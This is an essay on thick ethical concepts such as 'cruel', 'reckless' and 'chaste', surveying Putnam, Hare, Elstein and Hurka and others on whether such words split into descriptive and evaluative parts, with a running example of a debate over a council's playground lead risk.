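Putnam imagines a historian who calls a Roman emperor cruel and tells Carnap that the word is meant as a description. Carnap recognised two kinds of descriptive word. Observation terms, such as *blue* and *hot*, have a very simple test, and *cruel* does not. Theoretical terms, such as *charge*, enter science through a set of postulates, and the historian has none for *cruel*. The historian might reply that the word helps readers understand how the emperor felt and acted, and how other people saw him. Carnap would have had to call this nonsense too, although histories are full of such words.

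People also use "cruel" to condemn. If a parent asks what a child's teacher is like and hears that he is very cruel, nobody needs to add that he is not a good teacher. "He is a very cruel person and a good man" makes little sense unless the speaker explains when he is cruel and when he is good. But a historian who writes that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions may only be explaining the rebellions.

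Hare could accept all of this, since he also thought that thick terms both describe and condemn, and he could say that the historian is using only the descriptive part. Putnam makes the stronger claim that even the historian relies on an evaluative point of view to tell which acts were cruel. To support this, he draws on the outsider argument and on Iris Murdoch, who thought that a person can always come to understand a concept like cruelty better. He also raises his own objections to particular ways of splitting the word into descriptive and evaluative parts.

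### Why Putnam rejects the proposed splits

J. L. Mackie treated *cruel* as a plain description. He asked how the natural fact that an action is deliberately cruel, which he explained as "causing pain just for fun", could be connected to the moral fact that it is wrong. Putnam thinks Mackie missed the problem, because people need to evaluate an action to recognise it as cruel.

Hare defended a similar view of *rude* with a story about two schoolboys. One spits in the other's face, and the second boy quietly hits him. The teacher calls the punch rude, and the boy who threw it later grins and tells his opponent that he grants it was. Hare concluded that the boy accepted the description without condemning what he had done. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought there was something bad about being rude but that his opponent deserved it. Rudeness is sometimes right, but this is worth saying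 only because rudeness normally counts against an act, whereas nobody bothers to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

Hare also assumed that people who sincerely judge something bad must be motivated to disapprove of it. Putnam quotes Elizabeth Anderson's reply that boredom, weakness or despair can stop people from wanting what they judge to be good. So the boy's grin is poor evidence that he made no evaluation.

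Hare seems to have thought that *cruel* combines the description "causing someone to suffer deeply" with the judgment that this is wrong. Putnam objects that surgery before anaesthetics, like Little's spinal tap, caused pain but was not usually cruel. And someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from developing their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. If Hare replied that the victim still suffers deeply in some sense, *suffer* would no longer just mean feeling pain, *deeply* would no longer just mean a lot, and the description would not be free of evaluation.

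Convention might supply a better description. In 1967 the economist Amartya Sen, then working within Hare's framework, suggested that calling capital punishment barbarous might both express opposition to it and convey that it has features usually associated with barbarity. A debater could establish what people usually associate with a word with a survey. Putnam objects that this analysis turns sensible claims into contradictions. If *courageous* meant "fits the accepted standards of courage", Socrates could not have said that the accepted standards confuse courage with rashness. And when most Europeans came to think that capital punishment was barbarous, they could not have been noticing something that earlier generations had missed. A survey might still be evidence that a practice is barbarous, but it would not settle the matter.

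These are good objections to the descriptions that Hare, Mackie and Sen offered. But Putnam draws a much broader conclusion, that no one can state the descriptive meaning of *cruel* without using the word or a synonym, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence for that. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* lists his book among the works that present the case inadequately, as little more than a stubborn objection to two-part analyses.

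### Values in the choice of theories

Putnam also has an argument that does not involve thick ethical terms. When scientists choose between theories, they ask which is simpler, more coherent or more plausible. He calls these standards epistemic values because they concern what people ought to believe.

Putnam's main example is a theory of gravitation that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. Like Einstein's theory, it agreed with special relativity and predicted that gravity bends light and that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's laws. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them. They must have relied on something other than observation, and Putnam thinks it was judgments of simplicity, coherence and the like. Carnap tried for years to replace such judgments with an algorithm,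 but succeeded only for very simple problems, such as estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn from a sample.

Putnam, following Roderick Firth, argues that using the success of science to show that simplicity is a reliable guide to the truth already relies on epistemic values such as simplicity. People can learn about that success only by deciding which records of past inquiries to trust, and they use those same values to decide. He concludes that anyone who thinks science can be objective has to accept that at least some value judgments can be right, not that science is unjustified. Critics of ethics often complain that humans have no sense organ for detecting goodness, but the same is true of simplicity.

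This argument is about how people justify a statement, while the argument about *cruel* is about what the statement means. The claim that electrons have a negative charge does not praise or blame anything, even if physicists relied on simplicity when they accepted it. So a person could accept that all of science depends on epistemic values and still think that *cruel* can be separated into a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

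A judge in a debate who is deciding whether to trust a lead reading has to consider whether it is plausible and fits the other readings, but does not have to decide how much risk to children is acceptable. This second argument therefore does not rule out breaking a debate into purely empirical subclaims, although the judge will still need to decide what it is reasonable to believe.

### Sen and the measurement of poverty

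Putnam uses economics to show the practical effects of the fact/value dichotomy. In 1920 Arthur Pigou argued that some redistribution of wealth increases total welfare, because money matters more to the poor than to the rich. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded other economists that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's was meaningless. He also held that economics deals with facts and ethics with values, and that when people disagree about ends "there is no room for argument".

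Economists then looked for a neutral standard and adopted Pareto optimality. A situation is Pareto optimal if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Putnam considers this a terribly weak standard. It could not even count the defeat of Nazi Germany as an improvement, because the defeat made Hitler worse off. And if economists favour the standard because they think everyone's satisfaction matters equally, it is not neutral.

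Sen, who had moved well beyond his early views, proposed assessing well-being by people's "capabilities", their freedom to do and be things they have reason to value. These range from being well nourished to having self-respect and taking part in community life. Income is a poor substitute, since Sen found that men in the Indian state of Kerala were more likely to survive to old age than African American men, who had much higher incomes. Asking whether people's desires are satisfied can also mislead, because people deprived for a long time often learn to want very little.

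Putnam argues that nearly all the terms in this approach are entangled, including *well nourished*, *premature mortality* and *self-respect*. The sociologist Max Weber accepted that values influence which questions a social scientist asks, but thought they should not dictate the answers. Putnam agrees, but adds that the words social scientists use in their answers are themselves ethically coloured.

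Some of these terms are easier to separate into fact and value than others. *Premature* implies a view about how long people should be able to live, but once researchers have chosen an age, they can count the deaths below it. It is less clear what they would count to measure self-respect. Sen thought people should decide through public discussion how much weight each capability receives, and he expected the result to rank some situations and leave others unranked.

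In the same 1967 paper, Sen gave a reason to doubt that argument stops at ends. He called a value judgment "basic" for a person if no change in their factual beliefs would lead them to revise it. Someone may think the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output, but only because they expect this to cause inflation. If they learn that it would not, they may change their mind. Finding such a fact shows that a judgment is not basic, but no one can show that a judgment is basic, because nobody has considered every possible fact. In the playground debate, someone who says that any avoidable risk of lead poisoning is too much might think again on learning that the children would otherwise play beside a busy road.

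### Interwoven strands may still be different strands

In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Millgram (1995) rejects the distinction between facts and values but denies that thick terms refute it. He was writing seven years before Putnam's book, mainly about Williams, but his objections apply to Putnam too. Even if people could recognise cruelty only by sharing a certain evaluative outlook, this would not blur the difference between facts and values, just as needing a liver to stay alive and recognise most facts does not blur the difference between facts and livers.

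Millgram also extends Hare's idea of cancelling the condemnation with a tone of voice. He suggests adding a star to any thick term to show that the speaker means only the descriptive part. Critics may object that nobody could understand the starred word without the original. Millgram replies that programmers can learn what *debugging* means without thinking about insects, though it is hard to see how anyone could understand *hat-rack* without understanding *hat*. He wants critics to show that starred words are like *hat-rack* rather than *debugging*. He admits that the technique looks fishy, but says critics still have to explain what is wrong with it.

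Millgram reports Putnam's reply in a footnote: one could equally try to rescue the analytic-synthetic dichotomy by inventing a word for the purely conventional part of another word's meaning, but inventing the word would not show that such a part exists. Millgram thinks the cases differ because English speakers can in fact suppress the evaluation in a thick term. Even if he is right, a starred word would not help a judge much, since it comes with no new test for when it applies.

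Millgram adds that hardly any words in a natural language can be defined in other terms, so a failure to define the descriptive part of *cruel* proves little. Putnam does not answer this in the book. He could reply that people who want to split every sentence into factual and evaluative parts need to be able to state the factual part, and that it does not matter why they cannot.

Another objection is that a critic can accept all the facts and still refuse to use the word. In one of Putnam's own examples, a father teases his child until the child cries, and says that the child "has to learn to take it". The father may agree with everyone else about what he said and how the child reacted, but deny that the teasing was cruel. Putnam answers that the father is missing something, because he is obtuse or has a streak of sadism.

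Putnam uses the example against the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, who claimed that a long and fair enough discussion would reach the right answer. He imagines a community in which many people share the father's obtuseness. They argue honestly, listen patiently and never manipulate one another, but they never agree that the teasing is cruel. If he is right, even a perfectly honest AI debate could produce the wrong verdict if the judge were obtuse in the same way.

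Other critics reject a word altogether, as many people reject *chaste*. Putnam suggests that the two sides could discuss whether one ought to acquire the concept or the other ought to give it up, and he thinks one side may have the better reasons. But that question is evaluative, so he seems to concede that the facts behind a thick term do not force anyone to use it. He could concede this without weakening his case, because on the weak version of the fact-value distinction an evaluation can still be true.

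In *Disentangling Facts and Values*, Dall'Agnol (2013) accepts many of Putnam's criticisms but finds it unclear how Putnam avoids reducing everything to natural facts, a position Putnam himself considered inadequate. Putnam says that talk of justice and goodness cannot be reduced to physics, but that this is not a defect, since talk about what words refer to cannot be either.

### A split made for a purpose

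If Putnam is right, nobody could label every sentence once and for all as factual or evaluative. The word *cruel* would need one label in the parent's conversation and another in the history book. The labels would also depend on how we define a value judgment. "The emperor was cruel" is not a value judgment if value judgments are sentences that contain words like *good* and *ought*, but it may be one if they are sentences that praise or blame somebody.

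People can still separate fact from value for a particular purpose. The two sides in the playground debate could agree to treat the lead readings, the consultant's warning and the number of children as questions of fact, and argue separately about how much risk was acceptable. They would not have to show that the words in these subclaims are free of evaluation in every context, as long as neither side disputed them in this one. But the consultant had called the lead *dangerous*, and one debater might object that this already assumes an answer to how much risk is acceptable. The two sides would then have to revise the separation, perhaps by replacing *dangerous* with an estimate of how likely the lead was to cause a particular illness.

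## How separabilists split thick terms

If the two debaters replaced *dangerous* with an estimate of illness, they would still have to decide how much risk the council should have accepted. Many separabilists expect this kind of question to remain. They agree with McDowell that nobody can tell which acts are reckless without making some evaluation, but they treat that evaluation as a separate part of what *reckless* means.

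In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) set out this position in detail. They concede that the outsider argument works against Hare's original view, but they think it refutes only "the most simple-minded version" of separabilism. They also point out that non-cognitivists were not the only people to split thick terms. Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross all thought that moral judgments can be true and expected to define every moral word using a few thin ones and some description.

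### Burton's formula

In 1992, Stephan Burton proposed one way to split thick terms. On his analysis, an act is bad in virtue of some particular instance of a descriptive feature D. A selfish act, for example, is bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself before others. This differs from the more obvious formula, "this act has feature D and is therefore bad". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that formula makes D a descriptive equivalent of the thick term, because it implies that D is always enough to make an act bad.

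An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the extra words matter. Suppose a woman takes a benefit for herself when she could have given the same benefit to each of two other people. She may not count as selfish, but she may if seven people lost out. She puts herself first in both cases, so both have feature D, but perhaps only the second is bad because of it. The number of people makes the difference, and the meaning of *selfish* includes no such number. An outsider who could recognise every case of putting oneself first would therefore still not know which to call selfish.

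But Burton's formula does not specify which further details matter. If people can pick them out only by asking whether the act was selfish, the formula is circular as a definition. Elstein and Hurka object instead that on Burton's view, as they read it, no description, however narrow, picks out just the instances of D that make an act good or bad. Two equal distributions of wealth might then differ, with equality making one good but not the other. They prefer to keep the principle, which Hare also held, that whatever makes one thing good makes anything else like it good.

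### Descriptions that leave something open

Elstein and Hurka suggest instead that the description in a thick term's meaning is incomplete. Their example is *just*, as applied to ways of distributing money, happiness or other goods. On their analysis, calling a distribution just means saying that it is good and that it shares things out in a way that has certain features, which make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning specifies the type of feature, but not which features of that type make a distribution good.

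On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, this allows two people to share the concept of justice while disagreeing about what makes a distribution good. One thinks that just distributions are equal, and the other thinks that they reward people according to merit. If *just* meant "equal, and good for being so" to one and "proportional to merit, and good for being so" to the other, they would be using different concepts with the same name.

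The incomplete description still excludes many uses of the term. Someone who says that helping a stranger is distributively just has misused it, because helping a stranger is not a distribution. So has someone who calls a distribution just on the grounds that generous people brought it about, since their generosity is not a feature of how the goods are shared. Other cases are unclear. A utilitarian might say that the just distribution is whichever one leads to the most happiness, and Elstein and Hurka think it is unsettled whether this is a theory of justice or a proposal to do without justice.

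They treat one sense of *selfish* in the same way. Suppose someone chooses 10 units of happiness for herself over 11 units for other people. A strict impartialist thinks this is wrong, and therefore selfish. Someone who thinks people may give their own happiness some extra weight will disagree, but may still call it selfish to choose 10 units for oneself over 1,000 for others. The two can disagree about whether the first choice is selfish while agreeing on every number and on the meaning of the word.

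Jonathan Dancy, an inseparabilist, objected to the idea that a word could have some descriptive meaning but "not enough". He argued that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some neutral term. Elstein and Hurka accept this but deny that it damages their view. The descriptive part of *just*, taken alone, applies to all distributions, including the unjust ones. A neutral word with that meaning could exist, but it wouldn't help anyone find out which distributions are just.

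Dancy was responding to Allan Gibbard, who had proposed a similar analysis of *lewd* in 1992. On Gibbard's account, a speaker who calls an act lewd says that it goes beyond certain limits on sexual display, and that doing so warrants a special feeling of shock and censure towards the person who does it. The meaning of the word ensures that the limits concern sexual display, so nobody can correctly call an act lewd just because it was violent or arrogant. The meaning does not fix what the limits are.

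Gibbard was a non-cognitivist, and thought that a person who calls a feeling warranted is expressing acceptance of a norm, not stating a truth. Elstein and Hurka drop both this claim and the special feeling, and use *wrong* instead. People can therefore accept the basic structure whether or not they think evaluations can be true. If Gibbard is right, though, a judge who decides that an act was lewd is partly taking a stand on how people should feel, and she can't do that just by discovering facts about the act.

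### Evaluations inside the description

Elstein and Hurka think virtues and vices need a second pattern of analysis. Integrity, for example, involves sticking to good or important goals despite temptation. A man who keeps building his beer mat collection while the Nazis rise to power around him, and resists the temptation to fight them, does not show integrity. The description of how a person with integrity acts therefore already contains an evaluation.

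Courage works in a similar way. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, but a man who refuses a robber demanding "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Both accept a risk of death, but Elstein and Hurka hold that preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than the soldiers' lives and that a nickel is not worth dying for. They therefore analyse a courageous act as a good act in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, where this feature makes any act that has it good.

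This analysis contains two evaluations. The judgment that the act is good is a *global* evaluation, because it covers everything the word *courageous* applies to. The judgment that the act served something good is an *embedded* evaluation, which is part of the description and concerns the soldiers' goal, not their stand. A person could decide that Greek civilisation was worth preserving without having the concept of courage. But anyone who decides which ways of facing danger make an act good has already formed a view about which acts are courageous.

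Embedded evaluations explain why an outsider would misapply a thick term. Suppose a woman sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company did. People who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may call her courageous, while people who care only about results will call her foolhardy. An outsider who knew everything about the protest, but not how much the insiders valued symbolic protest, could not predict which word they would use.

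Elstein and Hurka use the same idea to answer Putnam's two counterexamples to Hare's account of *cruel*. They exclude the surgeons who operated without anaesthetics by adding that a cruel person either wants the suffering for its own sake or is indifferent to it. To include the person who painlessly corrupts a gifted youngster, they replace *pain* with *evil*, meaning anything bad for the victim. Losing the chance to develop a great talent may be a great evil for the youngster even if it does not hurt.

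This analysis is a good answer to Putnam's claim that nobody can describe cruelty without using *cruel* or a synonym, but it doesn't give a description free of evaluation, because *evil* is itself strongly evaluative. *Indifferent* is also evaluative if it means not caring enough. If it means not caring at all, the analysis leaves out people who care a little and hurt others anyway.

Many vices involve a comparison of values. Elstein and Hurka describe nepotism as caring more about one's children's happiness, relative to strangers' happiness, than is appropriate. Suppose a mother cares 20 times as much about her son's happiness as about a stranger's. She is nepotistic if the appropriate ratio is 10 to 1, but not if it is 30 to 1. Nobody could measure the appropriate ratio, even if psychologists could measure how much she cares.

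### An analysis of "reckless"

Elstein and Hurka do not analyse *reckless*. The following analysis is only an illustration of how their second pattern might apply to it:

> An act is reckless if it is bad and the person doing it knowingly exposes others to a risk of harm for the sake of goods too small to justify that risk, where exposing others in this way makes any act bad.

The facts about the playground would still matter on this analysis, but evaluation enters at each of these points:

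- *Harm.* A laboratory might estimate that the lead would lower a child's test scores by a tiny amount. The judge would have to decide whether so small a loss is a harm.
- *Goods.* The council may have reopened the playground partly to give children somewhere to play and partly to avoid embarrassment before an election. One debater might deny that sparing the councillors embarrassment was a good at all.
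- *Too small to justify.* Even if the debaters agree about the harms and the goods, they can disagree about whether the goods were worth the risk.
- *Bad*, and *makes any act that has it bad.* These words express the global evaluation. It will seldom be in dispute, because few people see nothing bad in exposing others to unjustified risks.

*Knowingly* looks factual, and a record showing that the councillors read the consultant's warning might settle it. If they left the letter unopened, however, some people would still call them reckless because they ought to have known, which would add another evaluation. The ordinary meaning of "reckless" may leave open whether actual knowledge is necessary, although a legal definition can settle this. Elstein and Hurka expect such gaps, and think that many thick terms combine an incomplete description with embedded evaluations. They ask, for instance,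 whether a courageous person's goal must really be good or whether it is enough that she blamelessly believes it is.

It is hard to analyze *courageous* without comparing the goods at stake with the risk. In 2020 Brent Kyle suggested that thick terms are thin terms with an unspoken completion, much as "Chuck is ready" can mean that he is ready for work or ready to party. His rough example was that *courageous* means true to a good cause despite risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this also describes many reckless acts. A driver who races through a crowded street to deliver medicine is true to a good cause despite risk. Calling him reckless rather than courageous requires judging that the delivery did not justify the danger.

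### Whether the smaller questions are independent

The analysis of *reckless* would help a judge only if she could answer the embedded questions without first deciding whether the council was reckless. Critics could accept the general form of Elstein and Hurka's analyses but deny that she could do this. They might say that a person must already be able to recognise integrity to know whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity. If the same is true of recklessness, the analysis would be correct but useless to the judge, because she would have to answer the original question before the smaller ones.

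Elstein and Hurka reply that this would make *good* mean something different in the analysis of each virtue. Someone could then know that a goal was worth dying for and still not know whether it was worth sticking to. It would also be a coincidence that the virtues fit together as they do. If the Spartans' stand was courageous, refusing a bribe to abandon it would have shown integrity, and the simplest explanation is that the same goal was good enough to make both true. They allow that people sometimes use a judgment about benevolence as evidence of what is good, but they think the goodness of the goal explains why pursuing it is a virtue.

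This reply is convincing for goals, since people often decide what is worth having without thinking about courage or integrity. It is less convincing for comparisons. Asking whether the playground's benefits justified the risk is very close to asking whether reopening it was reckless, and a judge who is unsure about one will probably be unsure about the other. Breaking up the charge would still show her what the disagreement is about, but it might not make the hardest part easier.

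McDowell also argued that no set of general principles can capture our moral judgments. Elstein and Hurka answer that if this is true, it is presumably as true of *good* as of *courageous*. General principles would then fail to capture a word whose meaning contains *good* for the same reason they fail to capture *good* itself. So the shapelessness of thick terms would not show that they have no parts, since it might come entirely from the thin terms inside them. In that case, a debater who replaced *reckless* with *bad* and *harm* would face the same difficulty with the new words.

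### Criticising the attitude in "cute"

Simon Blackburn gave a moral reason for splitting thick terms. In 1998 he considered people who call adult women "cute". In his view they are reacting to a childlike, unthreatening appearance, the men with admiration or desire and the women with envy. A critic wants to say that this appearance is nothing to admire in an adult. Blackburn argued that the critic can say so only if the appearance and the admiration are separate. If *cute* were indivisible, the critic could not accept that a woman has the appearance while rejecting the response to it.

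The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that inseparabilists can reply by accepting that *cute* always implies something about a childlike or unthreatening appearance, as long as the word describes more than this. A critic can then say that no appearance of this general kind makes it appropriate to admire or envy an adult. She needs only a rough description of what people are responding to, not a complete division of the word into parts.

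A debater who thinks *reckless* is unfair to bold decisions can reply in the same way. She can describe roughly what the decisions have in common, such as going ahead despite a warning, and argue that people are too quick to condemn it. Blackburn's argument is therefore a reason to let debaters challenge the words in a claim, but it does not show that those words have separable parts.

### Views on which the word has no parts

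Inseparabilists have to explain how a single unit of meaning can both describe and evaluate. The descriptive side is easier. Like *red*, the word *brutal* seems to pick out a real feature of things, and a competent speaker knows some of what its use implies. These implications need not be parts of its meaning. As Dancy observed, being a horse implies not being a wombat, but the meaning of *horse* includes nothing about wombats. The evaluative side is harder, because inseparabilists must explain what *brutal* has in common with *bad* if *bad* is not one of its components.

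Dancy argues that thick and thin concepts both matter to action without further explanation. To explain why water matters to someone, we have to mention something else, such as that they are thirsty or stranded in a desert. Nobody needs a similar explanation of why it matters that an act would be courageous. On this view, understanding *courageous* requires knowing both which acts are courageous and what sort of difference courage can make to what people should do.

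The main objection is that this depends on a disputed theory of reasons. Some philosophers, including Williams, think that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to her motivations. If they are right, courage, like water, matters to someone only because of what she already cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that words such as *chaste* also raise a problem, because many people deny that chastity matters at all.

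Simon Kirchin goes further than Dancy in rejecting the idea of two ingredients. According to *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, a review in *Mind* of his 2017 book, he holds that thick concepts are "as wholly or purely evaluative" as thin ones, and merely more specific. He claims only that his view makes better sense of thick concepts, not that he has a decisive argument against separabilism. His main argument, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thick Evaluation*, relies on a "liberal" view of evaluation, on which a concept can be evaluative even when the speaker is neither for nor against anything. On this view, someone who calls a remark rude has evaluated it, whether or not she thinks the rudeness was a fault.

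Critics of this view ask what evaluation is if it need not involve being for or against something. Kirchin treats whether a concept is evaluative as a matter of judgment, which depends partly on how central its positive and negative uses are to our understanding of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even *contorted* and *similar* might then count as evaluative. This would be a problem for a debate that tried to keep evaluation out of its final subclaims, because a judge who found two soil samples similar might already be evaluating them.

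Debbie Roberts starts from the properties that concepts pick out. She counts a property as evaluative if it is intrinsically linked to human concerns and purposes, many different underlying features can give rise to it, and none of those features guarantees it. Kindness seems to fit. Telling the truth can make an act kind, and so can keeping quiet, but neither always does.

The difficulty is that Roberts's account also seems to cover some ordinary scientific properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of evolutionary fitness, an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment. A thick coat may make an animal fit in the Arctic but not in a desert, and people have obvious reasons to care about which organisms survive. Yet biologists who call a bacterium fit are not praising it. Roberts could require a link to *distinctively* human concerns, but the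 encyclopedia argues that this would exclude too much.

Harcourt and Thomas (2013), in *Thick concepts, analysis and reductionism*, compare thick concepts to colours. Red is a specific way of being coloured, but nobody can define *red* as "coloured, and also such-and-such", because only being red distinguishes it from other colours. They think *brutal* stands to *bad* as *red* stands to *coloured*. Brutality is a specific way of being bad, which explains why people have reason to avoid it, but *brutal* does not consist of *bad* plus a description.

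Christine Tappolet kept Burton's formula but replaced *good* with *admirable*, so that a courageous act is admirable in virtue of a particular instance of D, the description. She thought that *admirable* had no such analysis because nobody could state its description. Harcourt and Thomas replied that nobody can clearly state the description for *courageous* either, and concluded that neither word can be split into parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that both sides may be wrong about *admirable*, which could simply mean "worthy of admiration".

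Thick concepts differ from colours in several ways. An act can be both selfish and brutal, whereas nothing can be red and yellow all over. Everything red is coloured, but many philosophers think that rudeness is sometimes not bad at all. Red is clearly a way of being coloured, but it is unclear whether cruelty is a way of being bad or a way of being wrong. If rudeness is sometimes not bad, that is also a problem for Elstein and Hurka, whose analysis gives each word a global evaluation that is always positive or always negative.

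None of these objections proves that thick terms have parts. Elstein and Hurka say that they have answered one argument for inseparabilism but have not fully defended their own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some advantages of splitting, such as explaining many evaluative concepts through a few basic ones. It also considers Hurka's claim that splitting explains how courage differs from foolhardiness, but notes that inseparabilists can agree that courage requires a good enough cause. They only have to deny that this requirement is a component of the concept.

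### Separable does not mean reducible to facts

The strongest separabilist analyses split a thick term into parts, but at least one of the parts that determine when the term applies is an evaluation. These analyses therefore don't provide a descriptive equivalent that a debater could use in place of the term.

| View | Does it split the word? | Does it yield a descriptive equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
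| Hare | Yes | Yes |
| Burton | Yes | No |
| Gibbard | Yes | No |
| Elstein and Hurka, incomplete description | Yes | Not without a further evaluation |
| Elstein and Hurka, embedded evaluation | Yes | Not without a further evaluation |
| Dancy and Kirchin | No | No |
| Roberts | No | No |
| Harcourt and Thomas | No | No |

Elstein and Hurka believe that some property always fixes where a thick term applies. If equality is what makes distributions good, for example, then the just distributions are exactly the equal ones, and an economist could check for equality. But the economist could not learn that equality is the right property from the meaning of *just* or from economic data. Someone has to judge that equal distributions are good because they are equal before anyone can use the data to identify the just ones.

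They also distinguish between what a community would call just and what really is just. To predict what the community would call just, an outsider needs to know which distributions its members *think* are good, which she could learn from interviews or a survey. So "most people in this town would call the council reckless" is an empirical claim, even though it is partly about values. "The council was reckless" is a different claim, and on Elstein and Hurka's account its truth depends on which harms and goods really matter, and how much.

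Debaters can therefore settle a charge of recklessness with factual subclaims if they already agree on the values involved. If both accept that no playground is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning a child, the judge needs only an estimate of the chance and evidence that the council knew about it. If they disagree on the values, there is an evaluative remainder, a question of value that is still open after the judge has decided every factual subclaim.

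Facts can more easily disprove a charge than establish one. Separabilists and most inseparabilists accept that thick terms have some factual requirements, even if no set of them is enough for the term to apply. If the council had replaced all the contaminated soil before it reopened the playground, it would have exposed nobody to the lead, and the judge could reject the charge without deciding how much risk is too much.

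## How people use thick terms: linguistic tests and surveys

A debater who wants the judge to decide only factual questions might offer to use *reckless* neutrally. She might say, "Whether or not the council did anything wrong, reopening the playground was reckless." Her opponent could answer that this makes no sense, because calling a decision reckless already condemns it. They disagree about whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or something listeners infer from its use. Linguists have tests for distinguishing the two, and researchers have recently begun to survey ordinary speakers about the test sentences.

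### What a sentence means and what it suggests

The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true. "Tom is a bachelor" is true only if Tom is unmarried, so nobody can consistently accept the sentence and deny that he is unmarried.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence. Someone who says "I regret joining the party" takes for granted that she joined it, and so does someone who says "I don't regret joining the party". The presupposition doesn't change when the speaker adds "not".

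A conversational implicature is a suggestion that listeners work out by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. If someone replies to an invitation with "I have to work", her friends will conclude that she isn't coming. But turning up would not make her reply false, and she can cancel the suggestion by adding that she will come anyway.

A conventional implicature is a suggestion carried by a particular word that doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true in the same circumstances as "Shaq is tall and agile", though the word "but" also suggests that tall people are not usually agile.

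Most philosophers hold the semantic view, on which the evaluation in a thick term is part of its truth-conditional meaning. On a pragmatic view, the evaluation arises from how people use the word in conversation. On intermediate views, the evaluation is a presupposition or conventional implicature, tied to the word by linguistic convention without being a condition of truth.

### Denying the evaluation outright

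The sentence "Teasing him was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds wrong. Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, uses sentences like this to argue for the semantic view. He finds "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" nearly as odd as "Jack is a bachelor, and he's not unmarried".

Conversational implicatures behave differently. "Some students attended" suggests that not all of them did, but a speaker can cancel this by adding "in fact, all of them did". She can also state it outright, as in "some students attended, but not all", without sounding repetitive. "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" does sound repetitive. Kyle concludes that *generous* entails *good in a way*. This does not imply that Nancy is good overall, or that the rest of the word's meaning can be stated without evaluation.

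A problem for this argument is that nobody would find it strange if Ebenezer Scrooge, in a community of misers who see nothing good in generosity, said that Nancy is generous and not good in any way. Kyle replies that what counts as "good in a way" varies with context, just as what counts as "a way" does. A clerk at a petrol station may say there is a way to get from Ithaca to New Haven, while a clerk at a bus station, thinking only of buses, says there isn't, and both may be right. The entailment therefore has to hold only in certain contexts, such as those where nobody takes the speaker to despise generosity. But Kyle identifies these contexts by whether the sentences sound odd in them, which makes that oddness weaker evidence that the entailment holds there.

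Kyle mentions another difficulty in a footnote. It is also awkward to say that Nancy gives a lot of time and money to people in need and is not good in any way, even though this sentence contains no thick term. He thinks something else may explain the awkwardness, or the description may itself entail the evaluation. A critic could conclude that both sentences sound odd because nearly everyone admires people who behave like Nancy, whatever *generous* means.

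### "Chaste" in denials, questions and conditionals

People who see nothing good in sexual restraint are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" or to say "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan".

This reluctance is puzzling on the semantic view. If "Isolde is chaste" means partly that her restraint is good, then a person who denies it or asks about it has not said that anything is good. Presuppositions and conventional implicatures explain the reluctance more easily, because both are usually still conveyed in denials, questions and conditionals, a pattern linguists call projection.

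According to Kyle, "Isolde isn't chaste" may suggest that she is *unchaste*, just as "She isn't happy" tends to suggest that she is unhappy, and a critic of the word doesn't want to imply that. Kyle adds that the question and the conditional treat it as possible that Isolde is chaste, whereas the critic thinks that nobody is good for this reason and therefore that nobody is chaste.

In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, Felka and Franzén offer a single explanation for all these cases, using *lewd* as their example. Someone who thought that nobody is bad for being sexually explicit could have said "there are no lewd people", so if she says only "Mick isn't lewd", listeners will assume that she thinks other people are. They conclude that projection does not decide between the views. Defenders of pragmatic views can still appeal to Grice's razor, the principle that linguists should not add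 something to a word's meaning if general facts about conversation already explain it.

The semantic view also implies, surprisingly, that a thick term applies to nothing if the evaluation in its meaning is mistaken. If *chaste* means partly "good for showing sexual restraint" and nothing is good for that reason, then nothing is chaste, just as nobody is a witch. A debater who saw nothing bad in taking unjustified risks would have to say that no decision has ever been reckless. On the other views, she could admit that the council was reckless but deny that this was a fault.

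Matti Eklund thinks it is wrong to treat objectionable words as applying to nothing. His position is hard to classify. According to Felka and Franzén, in 2011 he was sympathetic to the idea that the evaluation lies outside what a speaker asserts. But he has also suggested ways to defend the semantic view. One is that praise is part of the meaning of *chaste*, and that using the word also conveys approval of praising people for restraint. Critics might then avoid the word in questions and denials only because they do not want to convey this approval.

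### Setting the evaluation aside

Critics of the semantic view rely most on sentences that set the evaluation aside without flatly contradicting it, such as "Whether or not it's a good thing, Isolde is chaste". In Eklund's example, a speaker says that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and that she hopes it will be lewd next year. She clearly doesn't think lewdness would make the carnival worse. If these sentences make sense when people use the words literally, the evaluation is unlikely to be part of what makes the sentences true.

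The negative evaluation in a slur is harder to cancel than the evaluation in a thick term. "Whether or not it's a bad thing, Hans is a kraut" still sounds contemptuous. This is another reason to doubt Hare's use of slurs as a model for thick terms.

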